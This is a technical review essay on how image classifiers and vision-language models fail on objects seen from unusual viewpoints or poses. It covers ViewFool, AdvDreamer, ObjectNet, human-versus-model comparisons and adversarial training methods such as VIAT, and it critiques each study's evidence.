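Sometimes the photographs also got the same wrong label as the render. The classifier labeled the rendered bus a "harmonica" with 99.6% confidence, and it gave the photographs shown the same label with confidence between 39% and 69%. It labeled the rendered warplane a "pinwheel", but the photographs a chime, a go-kart and a mower. It labeled at least one frame of the keyboard "space bar", which is arguably correct because the space bar is part of a keyboard.

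Frames from one short film are nearly identical, so the 800 pictures amount to a test of eight objects. The test also has no control, because nobody filmed the same objects from random viewpoints. ResNet-50 misclassified the synthetic objects from random viewpoints 54% of the time. At that rate, filming eight objects from random viewpoints would give seven or more failures about 6% of the time. The result is good evidence that these errors occur with real cameras, but weaker evidence that the search was responsible for finding them. Hamdi and colleagues' photographs of a toy motorbike did include random positions, and the detector failed far less often in those.

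In a second round, the researchers left out the white paper and tested a chair, another keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light, the last two outdoors. ResNet-50 misclassified photographs of all four. It labelled the traffic light a canoe, although it had recognised the light with 98% confidence from an ordinary angle.

### ImageNet-V, a fixed set of bad viewpoints

On one graphics card, ViewFool took about 6.5 hours per object to fit a NeRF and another 4.5 to run the search, and all the experiments together took about 500 days of computing. Repeating the search on 100 objects for each of 40 classifiers would have taken another 750 days. Dong and colleagues instead ran the search once, against ResNet-50, and saved 100 rendered views of each object as a benchmark called ImageNet-V.

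Most of the 40 classifiers correctly classified 70 to 80% of ordinary views of these objects, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. The best, at 49.85%, was a large vision transformer trained partly by filling in hidden patches of images (MAE with ViT-H). Larger networks tended to do better than smaller ones of the same design. Training against small pixel changes did not help much, in line with what Engstrom and colleagues had found for rotations of flat photographs.

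Testing on a fixed set takes little compute, but this one's 10,000 images show only 100 objects, all on a white background. The images are also NeRF renderings, so haze as well as viewing angle may lower a classifier's score. The search targeted ResNet-50, so another network's score measures its performance on viewpoints that are difficult for ResNet-50, and its own difficult viewpoints may be different.

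The successor, ImageNet-V+, has 100,000 images of 1,000 synthetic objects. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), the same kind of transformer was the most accurate of the networks with standard training, but it reached only 29.37%. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) adds vision-language models, which also lost accuracy, though the larger ones lost less. In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in CLIP, which performed much better on sketches and other changes of style than on unusual viewpoints.

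### From one photograph

Few people will take 100 pictures of every object they want to test. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, need only one, and leave generative models to supply the rest. AdvDreamer works in three stages:

1. One program cuts the object out of the photograph, and an image generator fills the hole in the background.
2. A reconstruction model called TripoSR builds a 3D version of the object from that single view. The program then turns, shifts and resizes it.
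3. A second image generator puts the object back into the background and adds shadows.

The search again varies three angles, two shifts and the size. The object can rotate fully about one axis but only 20 and 10 degrees either way about the other two, and its size can range from half to one and a half times the original. These limits are much tighter than those of Alcorn and colleagues.

The loss is meant to work with any vision-language model. The model's image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, and its text encoder does the same for "a photo of a bus" and every other label. The program measures how similar the picture is to each text, converts the similarities into probabilities and computes the cross-entropy loss from them.

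The search uses the evolution strategy that Hansen describes. In each round, it keeps the ten candidates with the highest loss, picks the five most natural-looking and moves the centre of its distribution to their average. It usually converges after 15 rounds. One photograph takes about 15 minutes on a single graphics card, compared with 11 hours per object for ViewFool.

On Ruan and colleagues' images, the accuracy of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was 98% for the original photographs, 62.6% for images with random poses, 54% for images drawn from the whole distribution and 18% for images at its centre. Compared with random poses, the search lowered accuracy by about 45 points at the centre but by only about nine over the whole distribution. This gap is a warning sign, because ViewFool used a wide region to guard against accidents of rendering.

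### Whether a naturalness score rules out artefacts

A generator given only a front view of a bus has to fill in the back. If it does this badly, we learn nothing about buses from the classifier's error. Ruan and colleagues noticed early on that the search often produced distorted shapes and floating objects, so they trained a second network to rate each picture from 0 to 4 for visual realism and for physical plausibility. They trained it on about 120,000 images rated by GPT-4o, OpenAI's vision-language model, with corrections by volunteers.

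The score improves the pictures. GPT-4o's average ratings rose from 1.60 to 2.52 for realism and from 1.39 to 2.57 for plausibility. OpenCLIP's accuracy over the distribution rose only from 48.6% to 54.0%, so most of the errors don't depend on the crudest artefacts. The published formula has a minus sign that would reward unnatural pictures, but the higher ratings suggest that the program used the correct sign.

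The score probably can't do more than that. The supplement to the conference version, *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2025), compares the network's ratings with people's on 175 images. The network's ratings were within one point of people's 67.8% of the time, compared with 64.9% for GPT-4o, which produced most of the training ratings. Two random ratings on the five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time.

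An incorrect reconstruction can also look natural. TripoSR could give a van a smooth, well-lit back without doors, which no real van has, and the picture might still score highly on both scales.

Ruan and colleagues compare their results with untouched photographs. They don't include a control in which the object is taken apart, rebuilt and put back in its original pose, which would show whether the pipeline itself lowers accuracy. Their random poses are a partial substitute. On a visual question-answering test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75.4% on the original photographs to 56.3% with random poses and 50.3% with the worst ones. The search therefore accounts for only six of the 25 percentage points lost. The other 19 come from some mixture of ordinary pose changes and damage done by the generators.

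Another comparison in the supplement to *AdvDreamer Unveils* points the same way. It uses images from several sources that show the same categories.

| Source of the images | OpenCLIP wrong | GPT-4o wrong | Realism | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with unusual poses, OOD-CV | 17.3% | 2.0% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Photographs with unusual poses, ObjectNet | 23.8% | 0.0% | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| ViewFool | 45.4% | 4.5% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
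| AdvDreamer | 82.0% | 38.4% | 2.7 | 2.9 |

GPT-4o almost never failed on the photographs but failed on more than a third of AdvDreamer's images. The photographers were not looking for the worst possible pose, so AdvDreamer's better search explains some of the difference. AdvDreamer's images are also less natural than photographs, and the table doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

The ViewFool row also shows that results on ImageNet-V's images are dated. In 2022, no classifier got half of such images right. Two years later, a general-purpose model got more than 95% of a sample of ViewFool's images right, even though they looked less realistic than any others in the table.

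### Recreating the poses by hand

Photographs are a better test than any score of whether the mistakes come from rendering artefacts. Ruan and colleagues photographed 12 objects in ordinary poses, including a shoe, a laptop, a fire truck and a traffic light, and had AdvDreamer find a bad pose for each. They then recreated these poses by hand and filmed them, producing 3,807 frames. The table shows how often two models were right. LLaVA-1.5 is an open vision-language model that answers questions about pictures.

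| Model and task | Ordinary photograph | Generated image | Film of the recreated pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, naming the object | 100% | 0% | 51.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, multiple choice | 83.3% | 25.0% | 33.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, true or false | 100% | 25.0% | 45.1% |

OpenCLIP failed on all 12 generated images and on about half of the film. The researchers conclude that the errors come from the change of pose and not from poor images, and they attribute the lower failure rate on film to differences in the data and imprecise camera positions. Their results support a weaker conclusion, that pose alone is enough to cause about half of OpenCLIP's errors. The other half could be due to slightly wrong camera positions or to the generator, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

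The results also varied widely between objects. OpenCLIP recognised the shoe in every frame, the laptop in 99.5%, the tank in 90.9% and the forklift in 85%. It never recognised the water jug, and it recognised the rubbish bin and the fire truck in at most 1% of frames. So the rendered error recurred in nearly every frame for some objects and rarely or never for others. With only 12 objects, a different selection could easily have changed the average from 51.3% to 35% or 65%.

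LLaVA-1.5 had trouble with different objects. It picked the right answer for the fire truck in 67.2% of frames, but for the tank in only 5.3%. It never picked the right answer for the water jug from a list, but it answered true-or-false questions about the jug correctly in 99.5% of frames. Some of these errors depend on how the question is asked as much as on the pose.

As with ViewFool, there are no films of random poses for comparison. OpenCLIP's 51.3% is not far below the 62.6% it reached on generated images with random poses, so it is hard to know how much the search contributed.

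### MM3DTBench

Ruan and colleagues collected 215 of their hardest images, some generated and some filmed, in MM3DTBench, a benchmark for vision-language models. Each image comes with a question, such as what object is on the right side of the table. A model answers once by choosing from four options, such as washing machine, remote, oven and microwave, and once in its own words. GPT-4 then marks the answers from their text alone.

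| Model | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 46.5% |
| CogVLM | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| InternVL | 46.1% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-VL | 58.6% | 36.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 49.8% | 34.4% |
| ShareGPT-4V | 50.2% | 33.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 48.8% | 30.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 40.5% | 32.6% |
| InternLM-2 | 38.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.4% | 24.6% |
| Claude 3 | 35.8% | 24.2% |
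| LRV-Instruction | 23.7% | 13.0% |

Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions, so the last model in the table did no better than chance, and Claude 3 did not do much better. With 215 images, a score near 50% has a margin of error of almost seven points either way, so the order in the middle of the table is fairly arbitrary. The gap between GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 is far too large to come from sampling error.

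The benchmark mixes generated and filmed images and doesn't score them separately. Separate scores would be the most useful addition, because half of OpenCLIP's errors disappeared on film, and only the filmed images show a model's failure on a real object. A score from human viewers would also help, since some of the generated objects may be hard for anyone to name.

Ruan and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2025, but every model in the table dates from 2024 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published MM3DTBench scores for newer models. ViewFool's images quickly became easy for newer models, so these scores are probably a poor guide to models released since.

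## Comparisons across models and with human viewers

Most of the pose experiments tested only a few networks, usually ones trained on ImageNet alone. Abbas and Deny tested 38 much more varied networks on rotated objects. These networks had between 22 million and 645 million parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. The best network's accuracy fell by 14.5 percentage points when the objects left their upright pose, about a third of the worst network's drop.

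### Larger networks and larger training sets

The size of the training set explained much of the difference. Networks trained only on ImageNet did badly as a group, and those that had first trained on a larger version of it with 14 million photographs did better. The best had trained on 300 million or 3.6 billion photographs. Network design and training objective made much less difference.

Training on more photographs did not guarantee better performance. The best network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, had trained on 300 million photographs and beat the SWAG networks, which had trained on 3.6 billion and had more parameters. A smaller EfficientNet, trained by the same method on the same photographs, did no better than many networks trained on far less data. Abbas and Deny point out that the EfficientNets also trained on rotated and skewed copies of their photographs, whereas SWAG's copies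 were only cropped and flipped.

Rotated copies of a photograph can't show sides of the object that the original missed, such as the underside of a bus. The EfficientNets handled rotated images very well but lost accuracy when the object itself turned to show other sides. All the networks did worst when the object turned about 90 degrees.

Abbas and Deny found that most networks got worse when plain grey replaced natural backgrounds, but the best ones improved. They suggest that weaker networks rely on upright scenery for clues, while an upright road behind an overturned lorry makes the lorry harder for stronger networks to recognise. In a real accident the road stays upright, so tests on grey backgrounds may slightly overstate how well the best networks would perform.

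### Why 97% and 14.5% don't measure progress

The best network's 14.5% is not directly comparable with the 97% from Alcorn and colleagues, so the gap between them doesn't show that the problem has mostly gone away. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) cites 14.5% as the share of random poses that the network gets wrong, but in the original experiment it is a loss of accuracy, measured on objects turned about one axis. Almost everything else about the two experiments differs too.

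| | Alcorn and colleagues: 97% | Abbas and Deny: 14.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of poses misclassified | Accuracy lost compared with nearly upright views |
| Network | Inception-v3 | Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 |
| Objects | 30, many of them similar vehicles | 17, all easy for ResNet-50 when upright |
| Rotation | Three axes at once | One axis at a time |
| Size and position | Varied widely | Fixed, with the object centred |

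Abbas and Deny's harder test, which combined three-axis rotation with changes of size, is a closer match. The best network identified about 75% of those images correctly, but the objects were still centred and never too close to the camera.

Comparing networks on the same images is a better way to measure progress. In that harder test, changing only the network made a difference of more than 50 points. Newer and larger networks are much better at this, but nobody can work out how much better from the two headline figures.

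### Photographs with controlled rotation

Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on about 10,000 photographs from a collection in which people filmed everyday objects while walking around them. Accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, and four networks did nearly as well on these photographs as on the ordinary ones. This test is much milder than the one with renderings, because people who walk around a bench film it from every side but seldom from underneath.

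Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) controlled the poses of real objects in *ObjectNet*. They paid 5,982 people to photograph objects in their own homes. An app assigned each person a room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, and drew a box over the phone's camera view to show how the object should lie. People usually got within about 20 degrees of the requested rotation. The researchers discarded about half the pictures, many of them photographs of screens, which left 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object.

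ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in varied poses, shares 113 categories with ImageNet. On those categories, six networks published between 2012 and 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet photographs. ResNet-152 classified 29% of the images correctly. Since the images are photographs, rendering flaws can't explain the drop.

It is less clear how much of the drop comes from pose. Barbu and colleagues report accuracy gaps of 20 points between the best and worst rotations, 15 between camera angles and 15 between rooms. They ranked the settings from best to worst separately for each category, then averaged. They expected roughly equal scores if a setting made no difference, but ranking produces a gap even when the variation is random. Each category has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room, so even if the room had no effect, the best and worst of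 four rooms would typically differ by more than 10 points. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence about causes, particularly for room and camera angle.

*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, also criticizes the original test for giving the networks whole scenes, often with several objects in them, instead of cropping each picture to the labeled object. Some of the answers marked wrong may therefore have named something else in the picture.

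### What later models score on ObjectNet

The drop has since disappeared for the best models. *Perception Encoder* (2025) gives scores for several vision-language models of the same type as CLIP.

| Model | Parameters in the image network | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 categories | ObjectNet, all 313 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-core B | 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% |
| PE-core L | 0.3 billion | 83.5% | 84.7% | 74.3% |
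| PE-core G | 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2 B | 0.1 billion | 78.2% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| SigLIP 2 L | 0.3 billion | 83.1% | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| SigLIP 2 g | 1.1 billion | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| InternVL-C | 5.5 billion | 83.2% | 80.6% | 67.2% |

Within each family, the larger models gain more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The larger models also received higher-resolution images, which may explain some of this. Size alone doesn't determine the score, since InternVL-C has about 18 times as many parameters as SigLIP 2 L but scores lower.

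PE-core G scores 88.2% on the usual ObjectNet test, which has 113 labels, and 79.0% on all 313 ObjectNet categories. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, which leaves more room for confusion, so the 88.2% score doesn't mean that the model recognizes objects more easily in odd poses than in ordinary ones.

These are also averages over poses not chosen for difficulty, so a search could still find poses that cause failures, as GPT-4o's errors on AdvDreamer's images suggest.

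### How well people do

Model failures matter less if people fail on the same images. Barbu and colleagues report only a preliminary human accuracy of about 95%, from seven people who named the objects in the photographs. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D models, compares how often a network recognises an object from a random angle with how often it does so from at least one of 12 random angles. The gap is large partly because 12 tries give the network more chances to be right. A network that was right on 20% of images at random would be right at least once in 12 tries 93% of the time. Without human scores, it is unclear how many of the views the network gets wrong are recognisable at all.

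Ollikka and colleagues compared models with human viewers directly. They chose 3D models of 51 kinds of object that have a clear upright pose and look different from different sides. They rendered each in 180 random rotations on a plain background and gave the images to EfficientNet-L2, the best network from the earlier study. For each object they kept an upright view, a rotated view that EfficientNet got right and, if there was one, a rotated view that it got wrong. EfficientNet made no mistakes on six of the objects, so the final set had 147 images.

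The 24 observers, students in Finland aged 19 to 54, chose between a correct and an incorrect label for each image. The incorrect label was EfficientNet's answer if it had been wrong, and usually its second guess if it had been right. Half the observers saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, and half a second of flickering coloured noise followed each image. The observers then saw the same images again with no time limit. No one saw the same object in two poses.

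The researchers gave the same choice to five vision networks and seven vision-language models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
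| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| SWAG, the best vision network | 100% | 70.1% |
| Average of the five vision networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With enough time, 12 human observers were correct 98.9% of the time, making about four errors in 384 answers. SWAG scored 70.1%, but random guessing would score 50%. A viewer who recognised 40% of the objects and guessed the rest would score about the same as SWAG.

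The rendering can't explain the fall in accuracy at larger rotations. With the same renderer and 3D models, the five vision networks got between 91.1% and 100% of images right when the objects were tilted by up to 10 degrees from upright.

The two-choice format limits what the human score means. Someone who can't make out a strange metal frame may see at once that it is a stretcher when the only alternative is "matchstick". The experiment therefore shows that the images contain enough information to decide between two labels, but not that people would have named 98.9% of the objects unprompted, which is closer to the task Alcorn and colleagues gave Inception-v3. The vision-language models, like the people, received both labels with the picture, whereas the vision networks scored all their labels without being given the two options.

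### Images chosen with one network's help

Choosing images that fool EfficientNet puts other networks at a disadvantage because they share its weaknesses. The five vision networks were right on 80.0% of the rotated images that EfficientNet had recognised but on only 54.2% of those it had not. People did about equally well on both.

Ollikka and colleagues therefore also compare scores on the first group alone. People were nearly perfect there, and SWAG, still the best of the vision networks, reached 82%. The gap between people and networks is therefore real, but the overall score of 67.1% exaggerates how often these networks fail on random rotations. Nearly half the rotated images had fooled EfficientNet, whereas Abbas and Deny's results suggest that about a fifth of random rotations would. With that proportion, the networks' average would be about 75%. Even this may be a little low, because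 the wrong label offered was always one that EfficientNet had scored highly.

### What brief viewing does to people

When people saw images for 40 milliseconds, they recognized rotated objects about as well as SWAG did. They still got 90.2% of upright objects right, so the short exposure mainly hurt recognition of unusual poses. At 150 milliseconds, they regained most of the lost accuracy.

The flickering noise interrupts the processing that would otherwise continue after the picture disappears. For roughly the first 80 milliseconds, signals travel mostly in one direction through the visual system. After that, later areas send signals back to earlier ones. The vision networks have only this one-way pass. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people may need the feedback to recognise an object in an unusual pose, or may need longer to gather evidence. Eye movements could help when viewing time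 is unlimited, but they start too late to explain the gain between 40 and 150 milliseconds. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Similar scores could still hide different mistakes. To check, the researchers used a measure called error consistency. Suppose viewers i and j are right on shares p_i and p_j of the images. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on a share

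c_exp = p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j).

With c_obs for the share on which this actually happens, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

κ is 1 if two viewers fail on exactly the same images and 0 if their failures overlap only as much as chance predicts. For example, two viewers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of images by chance. If they agree on 79%, κ is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.5.

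The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with the errors of people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds. All five networks mistook the stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people got it right. People had trouble with a jellyfish because its outline looks like a lampshade in a brief glimpse, but the networks had no difficulty with it. Ollikka and colleagues conclude from such examples that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail.

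I would put less weight on the size of the difference than on its direction.

People who see a picture for 40 milliseconds often have to guess, which lowers their consistency with anyone. Each "human" in the comparison also combined the answers of three people, because no single observer saw all the images. The choice of images slightly raises the networks' consistency with one another, because all five do worse on the half that had fooled EfficientNet.

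### Vision-language models

Gemini 1.5 came within two or three points of people in 2024, so the weakness isn't common to all large models. The reason Gemini did so well is unclear, because Google has published little about its training. The 3D models were available online, so Gemini may have trained on pictures of them. Rewording the prompt changed scores slightly on the images that had fooled EfficientNet, lowering Gemini's from 95% to 91% and raising GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%. Claude 3 Opus's 45.8% is indistinguishable from guessing on so few images, and answers that matched neither label counted as wrong.

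Tests from 2025 and 2026 cover newer models but mostly measure reasoning about rotation rather than object recognition. In *RotBench* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to say how far a photograph had been turned. The two models both answered correctly at 90, 180 and 270 degrees for only five of the 50 photographs. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored over 60 points lower on puzzles about rotating 3D shapes than on the 2D equivalent.

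*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of photographs of products on a turntable. GPT-5.4 was 97.9% accurate at telling whether a product had turned, but only 53.1% accurate at telling whether the turn was small, medium or large. On that second question, people scored 88.9%, GPT-4o 42.0% and Qwen3-VL-8B 40.7%, while guessing would score 33.3%. When three open models had to choose the exact angle, over 90% of their answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees, and this hardly changed when the researchers removed the pictures. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity judged the rough size of the turn better than the models' own answers did, which shows that the models had some information they failed to use.

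A model can judge angles poorly and still recognise images well. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tests vision-language models on pictures whose meaning can change when turned upside down. The models could recognise the turned picture when shown it, but they failed to predict from the original what it would show upside down.

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested matching objects rather than naming them. Each set of three images had two of one object from different viewpoints and one of another object, and the task was to pick the odd one out. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, more than 300 people averaged 78.9. VGGT, a network trained to work out depth and camera position from several views of the same scene, scored 83.0, which is not significantly different. DINOv2-Large, which processes each image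 separately and supplies VGGT's input, scored 28.5. Training on several views of a scene evidently helps a great deal with changes of viewpoint, but VGGT doesn't name objects, so the result doesn't show whether it would identify an overturned bus as a bus.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the leading models of 2026 can name objects in unusual poses. Neither their trouble with angles nor the scores of Claude 3 and GPT-4o from two years earlier are evidence that they would fail. Ollikka and colleagues have made their images and code public, so their test would be easy to repeat, although newer models may have trained on the images.

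## Experiments that train on the mistakes found

The best vision models handle unusual poses better partly because they have trained on more photographs. A tester with a renderer can instead train a network directly on the scenes it got wrong. If the network then does better on new objects and real photographs, the rendered mistakes probably reflected a real weakness. If it improves only on the same 3D models, the mistakes may have been mostly specific to those 3D models.

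### A search inside the training loop

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its loss on a fixed set of images. Adversarial training puts a search inside that process:

minimise over θ: Σ_i [ maximum over w in W of L(f_θ(R_i(w)), y_i) ].

Here R_i(w) is the image of object i under the scene parameters w, and y_i is its label. The inner step keeps the weights fixed and searches for the scene with the highest loss for each object. The outer step keeps those scenes fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The two steps repeat because a network that has learned to recognise a bus from below may now fail on it from behind.

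Repeating the search takes a lot of computation. ViewFool uses 5,000 renders per object, so 60 rounds of training on 1,000 objects would take 300 million renders. Researchers therefore take shortcuts, such as searching only once or updating only some of the scenes in each round.

A lower error rate after training can be misleading. The network may have memorised the training objects, so the test must use objects it has never seen. It may also have learned to handle the old failures but developed new ones, and finding those requires repeating the search with the new weights.

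### Thirty objects, one per category

Alcorn and colleagues searched only once. For each of their 30 objects, they took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled and added 1,300 of them to AlexNet's training set. They gave each object its own new label and, in testing, counted either that label or the original ImageNet label as correct. They then drew a million new random poses of each training object and of seven new objects from the same categories. The table gives medians over the objects, and "confident" means a probability of at least 0.7.

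| | Original AlexNet | Retrained AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Errors on new objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| Confident errors on training objects | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Confident errors on new objects | 48.2% | 33.3% |

AlexNet learned to recognise these 30 objects in almost any pose but learned little about buses or ambulances in general. Alcorn and colleagues suspect that it used the grey background to tell the added images from ImageNet's photographs, and then used features unrelated to shape to tell the 30 objects apart. A network that recognised the grey background and picked one of the 30 new labels at random would be right 3.3% of the time. AlexNet was right on about 11% of poses of the typical unseen object, so a little of what it learned carried over.

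With only one bus in the training set, a network can't learn to distinguish the features buses share from those specific to that bus. Alcorn and colleagues thought that training on many more objects might help, but no large public collection of realistic 3D models existed at the time.

### A hundred renderings of oranges

Liu and colleagues repeated the search throughout training and tested the trained network on real photographs. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 categories, plus 100 renderings of oranges. In each round, they followed the gradient to change the light on the oranges until the network failed or the search had taken 30 steps. Slight changes were enough to fool the network early in training, but later it took drastic ones, and sometimes the search failed.

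The test used 500 photographs of real oranges lit by patterns from a projector. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 alone recognised 4.6% of these photographs. Adding renderings under random light to the training data raised this to 40.4%, and using renderings under adversarial light instead raised it to 65.8%. All three kinds of network scored about 77% on ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs.

This is direct evidence that training on rendered failures can help with a real camera. The 25-point advantage over random light may partly reflect stronger lighting changes, since the random changes were at most 0.5 per coefficient and the 30 search steps could make larger ones. Every test photograph showed an orange, so a network that had only become more likely to answer "orange" under odd light would also have scored well. Photographs of apples under the same projector would have ruled this out.

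### Errors that retraining did not remove

In both of those experiments, the added images showed poses or lighting that were probably rare in the original training data. Madan and colleagues tried the same repair on their two classes of random 100-number lists, where the training data had no such gaps. They added 20,000 errors found by their search to the 100,000 training lists, retrained the network and searched again. The second search still found an error from every starting point.

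They had expected this, because the errors came from the same range as the training data, so adding them only made the training set slightly larger. But this explanation seems incomplete. The errors lie near the edge of a class, where random lists almost never fall, so each error should improve the network more than a random list does. Perhaps 20,000 examples cover too little of an edge in 100 dimensions, and the retrained network misplaces the boundary somewhere else. Several rounds of searching and retraining might have worked better than one.

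### VIAT and its search for several bad regions

*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* presents VIAT, a method that uses many more objects. The researchers collected 1,000 synthetic objects, ten from each of 100 ImageNet categories, and fitted a fast type of NeRF to each. They trained on 90% of the objects and kept the rest for testing.

ViewFool describes the bad viewpoints with a single bell curve, which settles on one peak of the loss. If a sofa confuses the network both from behind and from above, training on one of these regions may leave the other untouched. VIAT's inner search, GMVFool, uses a weighted sum of K bell curves instead:

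p(u) = Σ_k ω_k N(u; μ_k, σ_k²).

Here u is the six viewpoint numbers before the squashing function limits their range. Each curve has a centre μ_k, a width σ_k and a weight ω_k, and the weights add up to 1. The search draws viewpoints from this mixture, renders them and adjusts the centres, widths and weights to raise the average loss, with the same reward for spread as in ViewFool. If an object has few bad regions, the surplus curves overlap with others or their weights shrink.

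Against ResNet-50, one curve produced errors at 92.1% of the sampled viewpoints and five curves at 91.6%. But the entropy rose from −10.17 with one curve to −0.69 with five, so the five curves covered far more viewpoints. Five curves of the old width could have added at most ln 5, or about 1.6, to the entropy, so the curves also became much wider. The search took three minutes per object, compared with eight hours for ViewFool.

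A full search takes three minutes per object, so searching all 900 objects would still take 45 hours per round. VIAT therefore runs 50 search steps for every object at the start and afterwards only ten more for a random selection of objects from each category.

The mixtures also shrank to a few viewpoints late in training, and the network overfitted to them. The researchers had noticed that different sofas confuse a network from similar angles, so half the time they showed an object from viewpoints found for another object in its category. This gives the network more varied views and makes it less likely to learn only the angles that make one particular sofa confusing.

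### New objects and new attacks

The table shows accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on viewpoints that GMVFool found for the held-out objects. GMVFool apparently ran a new search against each trained network. "Common views" are angles from which people usually photograph such objects.

| Renderings added to training | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, attacked | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, attacked |
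|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Common views | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Random views | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Views found by ViewFool | 85.7% | 58.8% | 92.7% | 82.0% |
| Views found by GMVFool | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

VIAT clearly helps with new objects, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Training on random views, which needs no search, gave about half of ResNet-50's improvement and 70% of ViT-B/16's. The search added another 26 and 16 points, respectively. The mixture of curves seems to matter less, since training with ViewFool's single curve came within about one point of it on this test. The mixture led by three to five points against viewpoints chosen by ViewFool, but even that lead could be partly chance, because there were only about 100 held-out objects.

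Higher accuracy under attack could also mean that the search had become less effective against the new network. The researchers therefore also calculated the range of viewpoints over which the prediction is guaranteed not to change, using the kind of smoothing that Hu and colleagues used for camera motion. For ResNet-50, this range grew by about 40%, from roughly 19 to 27 degrees when only yaw changes. These guarantees hold only for NeRF renderings, but they don't depend on how well GMVFool searches.

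### Smaller gains on photographs

On videos of real shoes, cameras, mugs, chairs and computers, VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of only 2.3 points. On ObjectNet, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. The gain was larger on MIRO, a set of photographs of isolated objects taken from all around, where accuracy rose from 57.4% to 65.9%. Training on random renderings raised accuracy on MIRO by only 1.4 points.

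One harmless explanation for the small gains is that people who film a shoe rarely hold the camera at the angles a search would choose, so retraining had few errors to fix. The result on MIRO fits this explanation. But part of what the network learned may be how NeRF renderings look, which wouldn't help with photographs. To separate the two explanations, someone could photograph new objects from the bad viewpoints and test the network on those photographs before and after retraining.

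The paper's most striking results are on ImageNet-V+, where ViT-B/16 rose from 11.8% to 75.5% and another transformer, Swin-B, from 24.0% to 79.3%. These gains are weak evidence because ImageNet-V+ shows the same 1,000 objects, including those used for training, and its viewpoints are a fixed set that earlier attacks on one version of ViT-B/16 had found to cause failures. Oddly, the retrained ResNet-50 reached only 31.3% on this set, about half its score under attack on new objects. The two tests must differ in some other way, perhaps in how many labels the network could choose from.

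### Omniview-Tuning

VIAT takes around 400 hours on a graphics card to train ResNet-50 on 1,000 objects, which makes it impractical for large vision-language models. Omniview-Tuning, by Ruan and colleagues, avoids rendering during training by picking the worst views from a stored collection of 4.6 million images of about 95,000 objects, some rendered and some from videos of real objects. Another model wrote the captions. It often misnamed objects seen from odd angles, so the researchers gave it the correct category first.

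The training loss, leaving out a constant called the margin, is

loss = L_caption + λ × Σ_i Σ_j d(z_ij, c_i), with j running over the five worst views of object i.

The first term pulls each image towards its own caption and away from the others, as in CLIP's original training. In the second term, z_ij is the list of numbers that the image encoder produces for view j of object i, and c_i is a weighted average of these lists over all views of the object. The distance d is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between z_ij and c_i, so an angle of 10 degrees gives a distance of 0.015 and an angle of 60 degrees gives 0.5. Before each round, the program finds the five most distant views of every object, and training pulls them towards the average.

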